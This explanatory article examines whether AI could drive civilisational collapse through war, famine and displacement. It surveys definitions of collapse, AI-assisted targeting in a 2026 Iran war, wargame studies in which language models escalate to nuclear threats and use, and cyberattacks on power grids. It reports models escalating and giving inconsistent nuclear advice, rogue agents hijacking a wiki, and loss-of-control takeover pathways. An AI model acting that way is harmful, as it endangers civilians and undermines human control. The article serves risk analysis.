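# Could AI cause civilisational collapse through war, famine and mass displacement?

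## What counts as collapse, and where AI could enter the chain

Civilisational collapse is a large, long-lasting loss of population, or of political, economic and social organisation, over a wide area. Historians and archaeologists mostly use the term for ancient cases such as the Western Roman Empire, the cities of the Indus valley and the Maya of the southern lowlands. People now also use it for a possible future in which a nuclear war or comparable disaster causes famine and mass displacement in industrial countries.

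Artificial intelligence (AI) would mostly play a part near the start of such a disaster. It could help to start or widen a war, or to wreck the systems that keep cities fed, and the resulting hunger and displacement could then cause further damage. Whether that damage led to collapse would depend on further steps, many of which have little to do with computers.

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text, images and computer code, and can then write, code and plan. When connected to other software, they work as "agents", which carry out long, multi-step tasks with little supervision. The abilities most relevant to collapse are finding and exploiting flaws in software, analysing intelligence and proposing military options, and giving technical help with biology and chemistry.

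### Population or complexity

Much of the argument over the word "collapse" goes back to two books. The geographer Jared Diamond (2005), in *Collapse*, defined it as "a drastic decrease in human population size and/or political/economic/social complexity", provided that the decrease covers a considerable area and lasts for an extended time. He wanted something between two extremes. If everybody had to die, the definition would leave out most of the cases that scholars recognise, though it may fit the Norse of Greenland. If any setback would do, it would let in the American downturn of 2008, or the Irish potato famine of 1846–1851, which Diamond excludes because he regards the fall in population as temporary. (Ireland is an awkward choice. Emigration went on shrinking its population for decades, and the island has still not regained its pre-famine numbers.)

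The archaeologist Joseph Tainter had earlier defined collapse more narrowly in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), as a political process, "a rapid, significant loss of an established level of sociopolitical complexity". "Established" means that the society had been at that level, or developing towards it, for more than one or two generations, so he counts the Carolingian Empire as a failed attempt at empire building rather than a collapse. "Rapid" means a few decades at most; anything slower is "weakness and decline". The signs he lists include fewer specialised occupations, weaker central control, less trade, less flow of information and a smaller territory under one government, but not a death toll.

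Diamond and Tainter disagree about whether population loss is enough to count as collapse. The Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europe's people without bringing down European civilisation. It was arguably a collapse by Diamond's definition, but it was not one by Tainter's. Tainter's definition also doesn't require anyone to starve. He counts the fall of China's Western Chou dynasty as a collapse. In 771 BC its last king died in battle and northerners sacked the capital, and China was not effectively united again until 221 BC. Yet Tainter notes that Confucius wrote during the disorder and that classical Chinese political thought took shape in the worst of it.

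Tainter's and Diamond's definitions also differ on timing. Tainter's limits how long the fall may take, while Diamond's sets how long the loss must last. A nuclear war could meet Tainter's condition of speed within days, but nobody could apply Diamond's test until years later, when it had become clear whether the survivors were rebuilding.

Neither definition sets a numerical threshold. Diamond admits that it is arbitrary how drastic a decline must be before it counts as collapse (quoted in *Notes on Jared Diamond's 'Collapse'*). In the 2005 review forum *Perspectives on Diamond's Collapse*, Tainter called Diamond's definition useful but not rigorously applied. He complained that elsewhere in the book, collapse can apparently also consist of lower living standards or damage to "key values".

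Steel, Giang and Mintz-Woo, in *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?*, start from a different question, why collapse should count as bad at all. The breakup of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century counts as a collapse under a definition based on lost hierarchy, yet most people would celebrate it. They propose instead that a society collapses when it loses the collective capacity to meet the basic needs of most of its people, at a minimum water, food and security, and that loss is hard to reverse. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* gives a very similar definition with two explicit parts, a variable that declines and a threshold that marks the loss of basic function. Tainter's view may be closer to these definitions than it looks. MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching handout *Collapse* quotes a later page of his book, on which the structure that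 "provides services to the population" loses capability or disappears.

Whether the Maya collapsed depends on the definition. Their classic period ended between about 900 and 1000 CE. Some researchers call this a collapse, pointing to drought, exhausted soils and a fall in population, while others hold that only a class of warring divine kings fell and that Maya society continued in another form. *Questioning Collapse*, a collection of essays by critics of Diamond, makes the broader argument that a society's continuity involves more than its population size and complexity. A 2010 post on the anthropology blog Savage Minds, also titled *Questioning Collapse*, describes Diamond and his critics as talking past one another on this point, which seems right.

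Steel and colleagues would call it a collapse if the people died of hunger, disease and war, but adaptation if most of them left for somewhere better. Diamond concedes that nobody knows which happened even in the best-studied cases. The surviving northern Maya cities show no sign of a mass influx from the south. Norse visitors to Greenland's Western Settlement around 1360 found nobody where hundreds had lived, and it is still unclear whether the inhabitants starved or died violently. An empty settlement is poor evidence of what happened to its people, and the same would be true of a modern city that lost most of its inhabitants.

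A broad definition of collapse like Diamond's covers both famine that kills people and breakdown that displaces them. Because the definition is so broad, anyone who uses it to claim "collapse" has to specify which loss they mean, how large it is and how long it lasts.

### State failure, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

State failure is smaller than collapse. In a state failure, a government loses control of its territory or can no longer provide security and basic services, but the damage may stay within one country and need not last. State failure can come close to collapse. Steel and colleagues (2024), for example, cite a description of Yemen as on the "edge of total collapse" after almost a decade of conflict. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu, Depledge and colleagues, 2022) counts state failure towards societal collapse only when it comes with a relatively rapid, enduring and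 significant loss.

The Mesopotamian floodplain, in what is now Iraq, is a clear case of collapse between the seventh and tenth centuries CE. Tainter reports that by the eleventh or twelfth century the occupied area had shrunk to about 6 per cent of its extent 500 years earlier, and population had reached its lowest point in five millennia. Many formerly prosperous areas lost 90 per cent or more of their tax revenue within a lifetime. The basis for city life disappeared for centuries across perhaps 10,000 square kilometres. Both Diamond and Tainter could call this a collapse, even though it was confined to one region.

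A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to people worldwide. The term has no precise definition, according to *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025), a review of research on what could kill everyone. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population by the estimates they cite, so it qualifies under a loose definition. It falls far short of the threshold used by Kemp and colleagues, which is the death of a quarter of humanity together with severe disruption of critical systems such as food. Some studies use a threshold of a tenth. The 1918 pandemic shows that harm can be worldwide without a collapse anywhere.

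An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so a collapse counts as one only if humanity never recovers. There is no known past example of an existential catastrophe. The standard hypothetical example is the impact of an asteroid like the ten-kilometre one that struck 66 million years ago, though some scholars expect that some human populations would survive even that. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, and they call extinction "a very high bar" even for several disasters in combination. A scenario can therefore be terrible, and worth great effort to prevent, without being existential.

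### The chain from conflict to collapse

The scenarios that link AI to collapse through war and famine share a common sequence:

1. A war breaks out, or an attacker strikes the systems on which a country depends.
2. The country loses power, fuel, transport or industry, or smoke from burning cities cuts the sunlight.
3. Farms grow less food, and less of it reaches people.
4. Famine sets in where stocks, trade and aid fall short, and people flee.
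5. Population declines, through deaths, departures and fewer births.
6. The survivors recover, or the losses last and the result is collapse.

Researchers have argued for parts of this sequence. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the most credible way for nuclear war to cause global catastrophe is that smoke from burning cities, factories and oilfields reaches the upper atmosphere and disrupts sunlight for years, causing widespread crop failure. Modelling teams disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Loss of infrastructure could also cause hunger. The review cites the astronomer Martin Rees's warning that a catastrophe which disrupted power and food supply chains would quickly make cities uninhabitable.

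Evidence for one link in the chain does not establish the others. A climate model can estimate how far harvests would fall after a given quantity of smoke, but not how likely the war that produces the smoke is. An experiment in which an AI system breaks into a simulated control room does not show that the power would stay off for months, let alone that anyone would starve. A famine in a country at war usually happens while most of the world still has food to sell or give, so it does not show what would happen in a worldwide shortage.

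A chain of events can be improbable as a whole even if every step sounds plausible. Its probability is the probability of the first event multiplied by the probability of each later step, given everything that came before it. For illustration, if a chain had five steps and each had an even chance of happening once the previous ones had, the probability of the whole chain would be 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3 per cent.

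That reasoning can also make collapse seem less likely than it is, because the steps are not independent. A war large enough to burn cities would probably also close ports and destroy fertiliser plants, so the later steps could be much more likely after a large war than after a small one. There is also more than one way into the chain, and each route adds to the total probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins count interacting risks of this kind among the reasons nobody can assign robust probabilities to such outcomes, though forecasters and survey respondents have still given estimates.

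### Trigger, amplifier, protection

AI can enter this chain as a trigger, by causing or helping to cause the opening event. For example, a commander might act on a false warning from an AI system, or attackers might use AI to shut down a power grid. It can also be an amplifier, by making an existing conflict faster, wider or more destructive. Finally, it can strengthen or weaken a society's ability to protect itself, which can matter at every link in the chain.

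Published proposals focus on how AI could cause harm. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins take three pathways to global catastrophe from an earlier overview by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside. In one, people use AI to wage more powerful offensive warfare, or AI contributes to military escalation. This pathway includes AI as both trigger and amplifier. In another, AI speeds up sciences such as biology faster than understanding and regulation can follow. This could trigger collapse without war, because a severe enough pandemic could disrupt food, water, power and law enforcement.

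The remaining pathway is the loss of human control over artificial general intelligence, meaning an autonomous system with superhuman ability to reason and plan. It is the most discussed of the three and the most directly tied to extinction, though many research leaders consider such an outcome highly unlikely. It fits the chain least well. A system out of control might start a war or attack infrastructure, but the review describes one that remakes the environment with no regard for human survival, which would not require a famine. All three pathways are arguments about what could happen, not records of a global catastrophe that AI has caused.

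Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg divide defence against extinction-level disasters into prevention, response and resilience, and the same layers apply to lesser disasters. AI might strengthen prevention by finding flaws in a utility's software before an attacker does, or strengthen response by spotting a crop failure early enough to move grain. It might also weaken resilience if ports and grids come to depend on the same few AI services and their staff forget how to run things by hand. Kemp and colleagues use "societal fragility" for the danger that smaller damage spirals into global catastrophe because of a society's vulnerabilities and bad responses. AI could add to this danger without creating new weapons.

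### How much of the danger belongs to AI

War, blackouts and famine existed before AI, so a scenario that involves AI is not necessarily one that AI made more likely. A scenario is AI-enabled if it could not happen, at least in that form, without AI. It is AI-accelerated if it could happen anyway but AI makes it more likely, faster or larger.

A cyberattack that leaves a country without electricity for months is AI-accelerated if a government's hackers could have carried it out without AI, and AI merely lets them find the weak points in weeks instead of a year. The attack is AI-enabled if autonomous agents mount it on their own and no person ordered it.

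Neither label shows how much AI contributes. AI's added risk measures this. It is the probability of an outcome with AI minus its probability in the same world without AI. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the chance of such a blackout over ten years is 2 per cent without AI and 3 per cent with it. The added risk is then one percentage point. It is still one point even if the attackers would use AI every time, because most of those attacks would have happened anyway. If AI helped defenders more than attackers, and the chance fell to 1.5 per cent, the added risk would be minus half a point.

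The risk that AI adds is the risk with AI minus the risk without it. The second number is always an estimate, because nobody can observe the world without AI. For blackouts and regional famines, the estimate can at least start from a long record from before AI. A full-scale nuclear war between great powers has never happened, so its baseline is a matter of judgement.

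## How AI could start or widen a war

AI could help start or widen a war by giving leaders false information, rushing their decisions, making them fear for their nuclear forces, or making it cheaper to fight.

Of the wars AI could start or widen, nuclear war matters most to the risk of collapse. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) asked which military uses of AI could kill at least a million people across several regions of the world, a far lower threshold than the quarter of humanity in *Climate Endgame*. They concluded that autonomous weapons probably could not do this on their own in the near term, and that the interaction of AI with nuclear weapons is the greater danger.

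Maas and colleagues use a classification by the security scholar James Johnson, which separates intentional escalation, where a government expects to gain from the step, from three unintended kinds. Escalation is inadvertent when a government acts on wrong information. It is accidental when human and machine failures together cause a weapons launch without a properly informed decision. It is catalytic when a third party provokes two others into fighting. A hotline between governments could help with all three unintended kinds, but it does little to stop a government from escalating intentionally.

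### False warnings and bad intelligence

In September 1983 the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged this a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He was right. Sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning.

Nuclear-armed states could hand part of Petrov's job to AI. For a false alarm to start a war, several things would then have to go wrong in a row:

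1. A sensor picks up something ambiguous, or an adversary feeds it false data.
2. The software classifies it as an attack. (Nobody has recordings of a real nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to train the software on tests and simulations.)
3. The officers on duty believe the software and pass the warning up.
4. Leaders order a launch before anyone disproves the alarm.

Each step has a safeguard. Officers can check a satellite warning against ground radar or doubt the software, and a leader can refuse to launch. Leaders are also under less pressure to launch quickly if they expect enough of their weapons to survive a first strike. Britain, for example, relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear force, so it would gain little by firing in response to a warning.

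AI might well be better than older software at telling clouds from missiles, but fewer false alarms do not guarantee less danger. Maas and colleagues point to "normal accident theory", which holds that accidents are inevitable in complex systems. On this view, adding automatic parts or fail-safes can sometimes raise the overall risk, because the system becomes harder to understand and its operators trust it too much. As an invented example, suppose an old system gives ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 99 per cent of them. A new system gives only two, but officers trust it more and catch 90 per cent. The expected number of false alarms they miss doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2 per decade.

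False information can also reach leaders from outside the warning system. Someone could fabricate a recording of a general giving orders, or break into a military network. Some networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a government that finds an intruder there may think an enemy is preparing to disable its nuclear weapons. The intruder might have had another aim, or might be a third country hoping for that reaction. A direct line between the two capitals would help most in such cases, provided both sides answer and believe what they hear.

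### Human control of nuclear weapons

The Soviet Union came close to automating the decision to launch its nuclear weapons. Late in the Cold War it deployed Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", which could be switched on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin, it would launch the Soviet arsenal semi-automatically, with a small number of human operators still involved.

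Few governments seem to want to go further than that. In 2023 Maas and colleagues found little serious interest in automating nuclear command. Some American commentators had called for an American "Dead Hand", but senior defence officials said that a human would always take part in the decision. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said "in some form" that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

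These commitments make a machine-ordered launch less likely, if governments keep them. They do much less to prevent a launch based on a false warning, because they cover the decision to launch but not the information behind it. A president with only a few minutes to approve a software-written recommendation, based on a software-generated warning, would still meet the requirement for human control. More useful commitments would also cover the earlier steps, such as a promise never to launch on a warning that only one kind of sensor supports.

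AI can also affect nuclear forces without being part of the chain of command. Maas and colleagues mention electricity grids, intelligence databases and the vehicles that carry warheads. A promise about launch decisions would not cover any of these.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

Decision-support software, which gathers information, proposes targets or advises commanders, is already in use in a major war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Donald Trump gave the order, and reporting on AI in the war covers how American forces fought, not why the war began.

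American commanders used Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, surveillance feeds and other intelligence and helps to pick targets. It grew out of a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). Citing unnamed people familiar with the system, the *Washington Post* reported that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets during preparations for the attack, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Pentagon did not immediately respond to the newspaper, and Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

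*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. The first day's pace was about one target every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long anyone had to consider each target, because planners chose many in advance and many people worked at once.

It is unclear how much AI contributed to that pace. Newsmax assumes that Maven played a central role because the strikes came so quickly, but the Pentagon and Palantir would not comment on its performance. The United States also fought very large air campaigns in 1991 and 2003 without Maven. On the public evidence, AI at most sped up the campaign.

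The worst known mistake of the war shows how hard it is to tell whether AI is to blame. A missile hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 165 people, many of them children. That figure comes from Iranian state media, and The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* notes that nobody had independently verified it. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, sources familiar with a preliminary Pentagon inquiry said that the military had used out-of-date coordinates from its own intelligence agency. Neither account establishes that AI picked the school, though outdated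 data is the kind of error that a fast system passes along and a person with more time might catch.

The evidence so far does not support the argument that AI targeting should make strikes more precise. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after AI was introduced, although that alone does not show that AI was the cause. Anthropic reported that an Iran-linked adversary had also used AI, in this case Claude, in an attempt to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

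### Decisions that outrun their checks

Researchers call the shrinking of planning time from weeks to minutes "decision compression". David Leslie, who studies the ethics of technology at Queen Mary University of London, warns that "cognitive off-loading" may leave people who must approve a strike feeling detached from it because a machine has done the thinking. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, says that AI makes mistakes and humans need to check its output.

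Fast and badly checked targeting could widen a war if the software proposed a target that the enemy valued more than the attackers realised, such as a command post that also serves nuclear forces. A tired commander with hundreds of targets to approve would also have to let it through, and the enemy would have to see the strike as the start of a larger attack and respond in kind. The main safeguard is the person who approves the strike, but that person needs enough time and information to judge the target, and the authority to refuse it. Militaries could help by setting a minimum review time for any target near nuclear forces or national leaders, and by having a second team check those targets without seeing the software's ranking.

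Leaders can also over-trust AI. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in the Iran war had largely worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the problem was that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". In late November 2026, almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

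If Feldstein is right, fast targeting made the war longer or larger by persuading leaders that they could win it quickly. This is one expert's interpretation, and it is hard to test. Leaders can also expect a quick victory without AI, as many did in 1914.

### What language models do in simulated crises

The use of language models is shifting from proposing targets towards advising on strategy, so researchers have begun to test what the models recommend in a crisis. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented countries and found that most models escalated, suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis without nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers changed the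 scenario.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) describes a more elaborate experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played itself once, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time.

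The models chose their actions from a ladder of 30 options, adapted from one that the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. It ran from complete surrender through diplomatic protest and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Payne scored each option on a scale up to 1,000, but the models saw only the descriptions. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

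Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose an option at the level of nuclear signalling or above, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three rungs higher. Only the side whose choice was replaced knew that it was an accident.

The table shows how often each model reached each level, calculated from Payne's percentages. Each model appears 14 times, because a game it plays against itself counts twice.

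| Level reached | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling or higher | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Tactical nuclear threshold or higher | 12 | 11 | 9 |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack or higher | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategic nuclear war, by choice | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Strategic nuclear war, by accident | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 per cent of games. That figure may be somewhat too high, because it counts every choice above the tactical threshold, including two options that are only threats to destroy cities. A model could make such a threat without having fired anything. In one game, Claude chose one precisely because it stayed "below actual nuclear use".

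All-out nuclear war happened in three games, and only one of the three was a deliberate choice, by Gemini. GPT-5.2 got there twice by accident. Once it had chosen a final warning and once a campaign of several tactical strikes, and the accident rule did the rest. (Three of the paper's footnotes describe these as choices, but the main text is clear that they were not.)

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. In open-ended games, it crossed the tactical threshold in one of six appearances and lost every game against the other models. In deadline games, it crossed the threshold in all eight appearances and won 75 per cent. Its median peak on the scale rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between the two threats against cities). Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure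 from the effects of the scenarios themselves.

None of the models chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but the rules discouraged concessions. The side that escalated further on a turn gained territory in proportion to the difference, and enough territory won the game. Both sides lost from all-out war only if both chose it on the same turn. Gemini's deliberate attack came in a scenario where the players' instructions said that success required "decisive nuclear action". A human player told to win this game would probably escalate as well.

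In August 2026, Jensen and colleagues instead asked eight models one-off questions with no opponent and no score. Their 151 scenarios included 76 about escalation, in which a model had to recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They put each prompt to every model five times, which gave about 380,000 answers.

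Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model. GPT-5.2, which was in both studies, crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in most of its appearances in Payne's games but almost never recommended nuclear use in this study. The rates evidently depend heavily on the rules and the question, so neither set is a reliable estimate of the chance that an AI adviser would call for a nuclear strike.

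The benchmark's more useful finding may be that models often answer the same prompt inconsistently. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that part of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and they had no human answers for comparison.

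A role-playing model cannot show what a government would do. It has no voters, generals or family to consider, and it will not die if it chooses wrongly. Its training data includes a lot of Cold War strategy, some of which treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable. Real leaders also argue with their staff, stall, and phone each other. In every nuclear crisis on record, they have stopped short of using the weapons.

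Simulations can show what advice a government might get from such a model. A model that gives more hawkish advice as a deadline approaches, or a different answer on the second try, could influence a decision even if people still formally make it. Staff can guard against this by asking several models the same question many times, in different wordings, and showing the leader how much the answers differ. No study described here tested whether officials would follow such advice, so the results don't show whether it would lead to a real war.

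### Tracking a rival's nuclear forces

A country can safely wait out a doubtful warning of attack only if its nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. Nuclear states therefore hide some of these weapons in submarines and on mobile launchers. AI could make them easier to find by searching satellite images for launchers or by guiding cheap naval drones that follow submarines.

A first strike that disarms the enemy has to be almost perfect. Suppose a country has 60 mobile launchers and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 60 is 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 5 per cent. If the chance for each launcher is 99 per cent, the chance of destroying them all is about 55 per cent. A small improvement in tracking can therefore greatly raise the chance of destroying every launcher, but only when tracking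 is already extremely good.

AI may not get that far soon. Maas and colleagues cite the argument that militaries lack enough reliable images of targets such as mobile launchers to train the software, and that this will remain an obstacle. Militaries can also protect their launchers by using decoys, moving the launchers more often or keeping them under cover.

However, the tracking could make war more likely even if it doesn't work, as long as a government believes that its rival might soon find its weapons. That government might then put its forces on higher alert, let officers launch without waiting for orders from the capital, or decide in a crisis to fire first while it still can. Each of these makes a false alarm more dangerous. Drones that loiter near submarines or launchers could prompt the same reactions even if their owner only wanted to watch.

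The main safeguard is a nuclear force that can survive an attack and whose owner is confident that it can. Rivals could strengthen that confidence by agreeing to keep drones away from each other's submarine patrol areas, though the agreement would be hard to verify. More nuclear weapons would also make a disarming strike harder, but if war still happened, it would be larger.

### Cheap autonomous weapons

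Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without a human operator. A 2017 survey counted 49 deployed systems with that ability, many of them defensive. A 2021 United Nations report suggested that a Turkish-made drone had autonomously attacked retreating soldiers in Libya.

Some writers fear that swarms of small armed drones could become weapons of mass destruction. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has estimated that killing 100,000 people this way would cost $40 million. He assumed that each drone costs $100 and half of them fail, so the attacker needs 200,000 drones for $20 million, and he doubled that to pay for delivery. For comparison, Maas and colleagues cited an estimate of $18 million to $53 million for a single North Korean nuclear warhead. They doubted that anyone could build enough drones for a global catastrophe in the next decade or so, partly because a 2019 forecast put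 the world's military purchases of attack drones at only about 2,000 over ten years.

The war in Ukraine has made that forecast look badly wrong, since both armies have used small attack drones in enormous numbers. Most of those drones have had human pilots, but factories can clearly produce the hardware. The other part of the argument holds up better. A state that wants to destroy cities has nuclear weapons for that, and a terrorist group would struggle to assemble such a fleet unnoticed.

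Cheap drones could more plausibly lead to catastrophe by making smaller wars easier to start. A leader who can attack without risking soldiers' lives faces less opposition at home and may take chances that would otherwise look foolish. The small war would then have to escalate, which could happen if a drone swarm hit the wrong ship, or if two sides' drones started shooting at each other before any officer understood what was going on.

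Unmanned weapons can also help keep a crisis from escalating. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying the likely deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would have been under far more pressure to go ahead if the aircraft had carried a crew. Drones may therefore make a first attack more likely but retaliation less likely, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

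Requiring a human to authorise each attack is the obvious safeguard, but this gets harder as drones multiply and jamming cuts their links to operators. Militaries can still limit where and for how long a weapon may act on its own, and keep it away from nuclear forces. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in a United Nations forum since 2014. Maas and colleagues note that states have restricted other weapons, including blinding lasers, so an agreement on autonomous ones is possible. Rivals could also agree in advance on how to report a stray drone, so that the other side learns of the mistake before deciding how to respond.

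## How AI-assisted attacks could disable electricity, industry and the workforce

A country can lose the systems that keep it fed without a missile strike. Losing electricity is the most dangerous, because water pumps, petrol stations, tills, cold stores and hospitals all run on it. Engineers call it a cascading failure when a breakdown in one system spreads to others that depend on it. A severe pandemic could stop many of the same services, even with the equipment intact, if too few people came to work.

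### How a long blackout spreads

In *What happens during a blackout* (2011), Petermann, Bradke and colleagues advised the German parliament on the effects of a hypothetical power cut lasting at least two weeks across several German states. The table gives their rough estimates of times to failure.

| System | How long it keeps working | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Telephones | Landlines fail at once; mobile networks mostly overload within minutes | Many people cannot reach the emergency services |
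| Fuel pumps | Most petrol stations stop at once | Car traffic falls sharply after 24 hours |
| Payments | Cash machines stop at once; many banks close after a few days | People cannot pay for food |
| Water | Storage and backup power mostly last a few hours | High-lying areas get none; toilets block; fires spread more easily |
| Refrigeration | Few food warehouses have backup power for more than two days | Chilled and frozen stock spoils |
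| Food shops | A few days | Shelves empty |
| Hospitals | Limited service on generators, with a marked decline after 24 hours | Medical care largely collapses within a week |

The failures make each other worse. German hospitals could run out of diesel while the country still had plenty. Germany holds large oil reserves by law, and tankers can fill up from storage tanks by gravity, but drivers would have to get instructions without telephones and then get through jammed city roads. Hospitals would also take in patients from care homes and dialysis centres that had closed. On farms, the fuel for emergency generators generally lasts about 24 hours, and animals in large pig and poultry sheds often die within hours without power. Factories would stop too, including those that make fertiliser, which would affect later harvests.

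Petermann and colleagues concluded that it would be almost impossible to prevent "a collapse of society as a whole". They used "collapse" more loosely than Diamond or Tainter, since two terrible weeks are not a lasting loss. They expected both violence and cooperation, and called many common assumptions about panic dubious.

Puerto Rico is one of the closest real examples of a society losing its grid. Hurricane Maria wrecked the island's grid in September 2017, and the last customers waited about 11 months for power. Researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths from all the storm's effects over the following five and a half months. Puerto Rican society did not collapse, but the American mainland sent food, fuel and repair crews. A country that lost its whole grid would need that help from abroad.

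### What makes an outage last

Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 in one of Europe's largest blackouts. The outage paralysed infrastructure for several hours (Müller, 2025, *After the blackout in Spain and Portugal, is Germany prepared*), and most customers had electricity again by the next morning. The grid had shut itself down, but its main equipment still worked.

Physical damage to equipment can make a power cut last months instead of hours. Engineers can reset a switch as soon as they reach it, but they cannot quickly replace a large transformer, the machine that changes the voltage between long-distance lines and local networks. Manufacturers mostly build these to order, some weigh hundreds of tonnes, and a new one commonly takes a year or more to arrive. Utilities keep some spares, so they can manage the loss of two or three transformers, but they might not be able to manage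 the loss of dozens at once.

Restarting a dead grid also takes time. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators begin with the few that don't, such as some hydroelectric plants, and reconnect the rest piece by piece while keeping supply and demand in balance. TCRH's *Blackout*, a page from a German rescue-training centre, puts this at days or weeks. Spain and Portugal restarted their grids in less than a day, with help from power lines to France and Morocco. If a restart takes too long, the backup batteries in substations and telephone networks run down, which can delay it further.

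Ukraine provides two measured cases of a cyberattack on a power grid. On 23 December 2015, intruders cut power at three regional distribution companies, leaving about 225,000 customers without electricity, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, by the American cybersecurity agency CISA. The American government later blamed Russian state hackers. *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from CyOTE, an American programme for protecting industrial systems, counts more than 50 affected substations and dates the attackers' preparations to as early as May 2014, about 19 months before the outage.

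Power came back within one to six hours because staff drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand (LMU lecture notes, 2026). The companies needed months to restore their computer systems, so the outage could have lasted much longer if the grid had depended on those systems.

The 2016 attack, on 17 December, hit a single transmission substation outside Kyiv. It cut off power equal to roughly a fifth of the capital's electricity use for about an hour, and staff again restored it by hand. The security company Dragos later argued that the attackers had tried and failed to cause lasting physical damage. If so, even a well-resourced group with a year's experience of Ukraine's grid could not cause a long outage.

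Unlike the hackers, Russian missiles and drones have destroyed power stations and transformers across Ukraine since 2022, causing rolling blackouts over several winters. Ukraine's cities have kept going thanks to constant repairs and to equipment and electricity from neighbouring countries. Cruder sabotage can also work. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports two low-tech attacks on German power infrastructure at about the time that people were worrying about runaway AI agents. People can already attack grids in all these ways without AI.

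### How well AI can break into networks

Much of the best public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading AI models. It has the models attack simulated computer networks, called "cyber ranges", and records how far they get.

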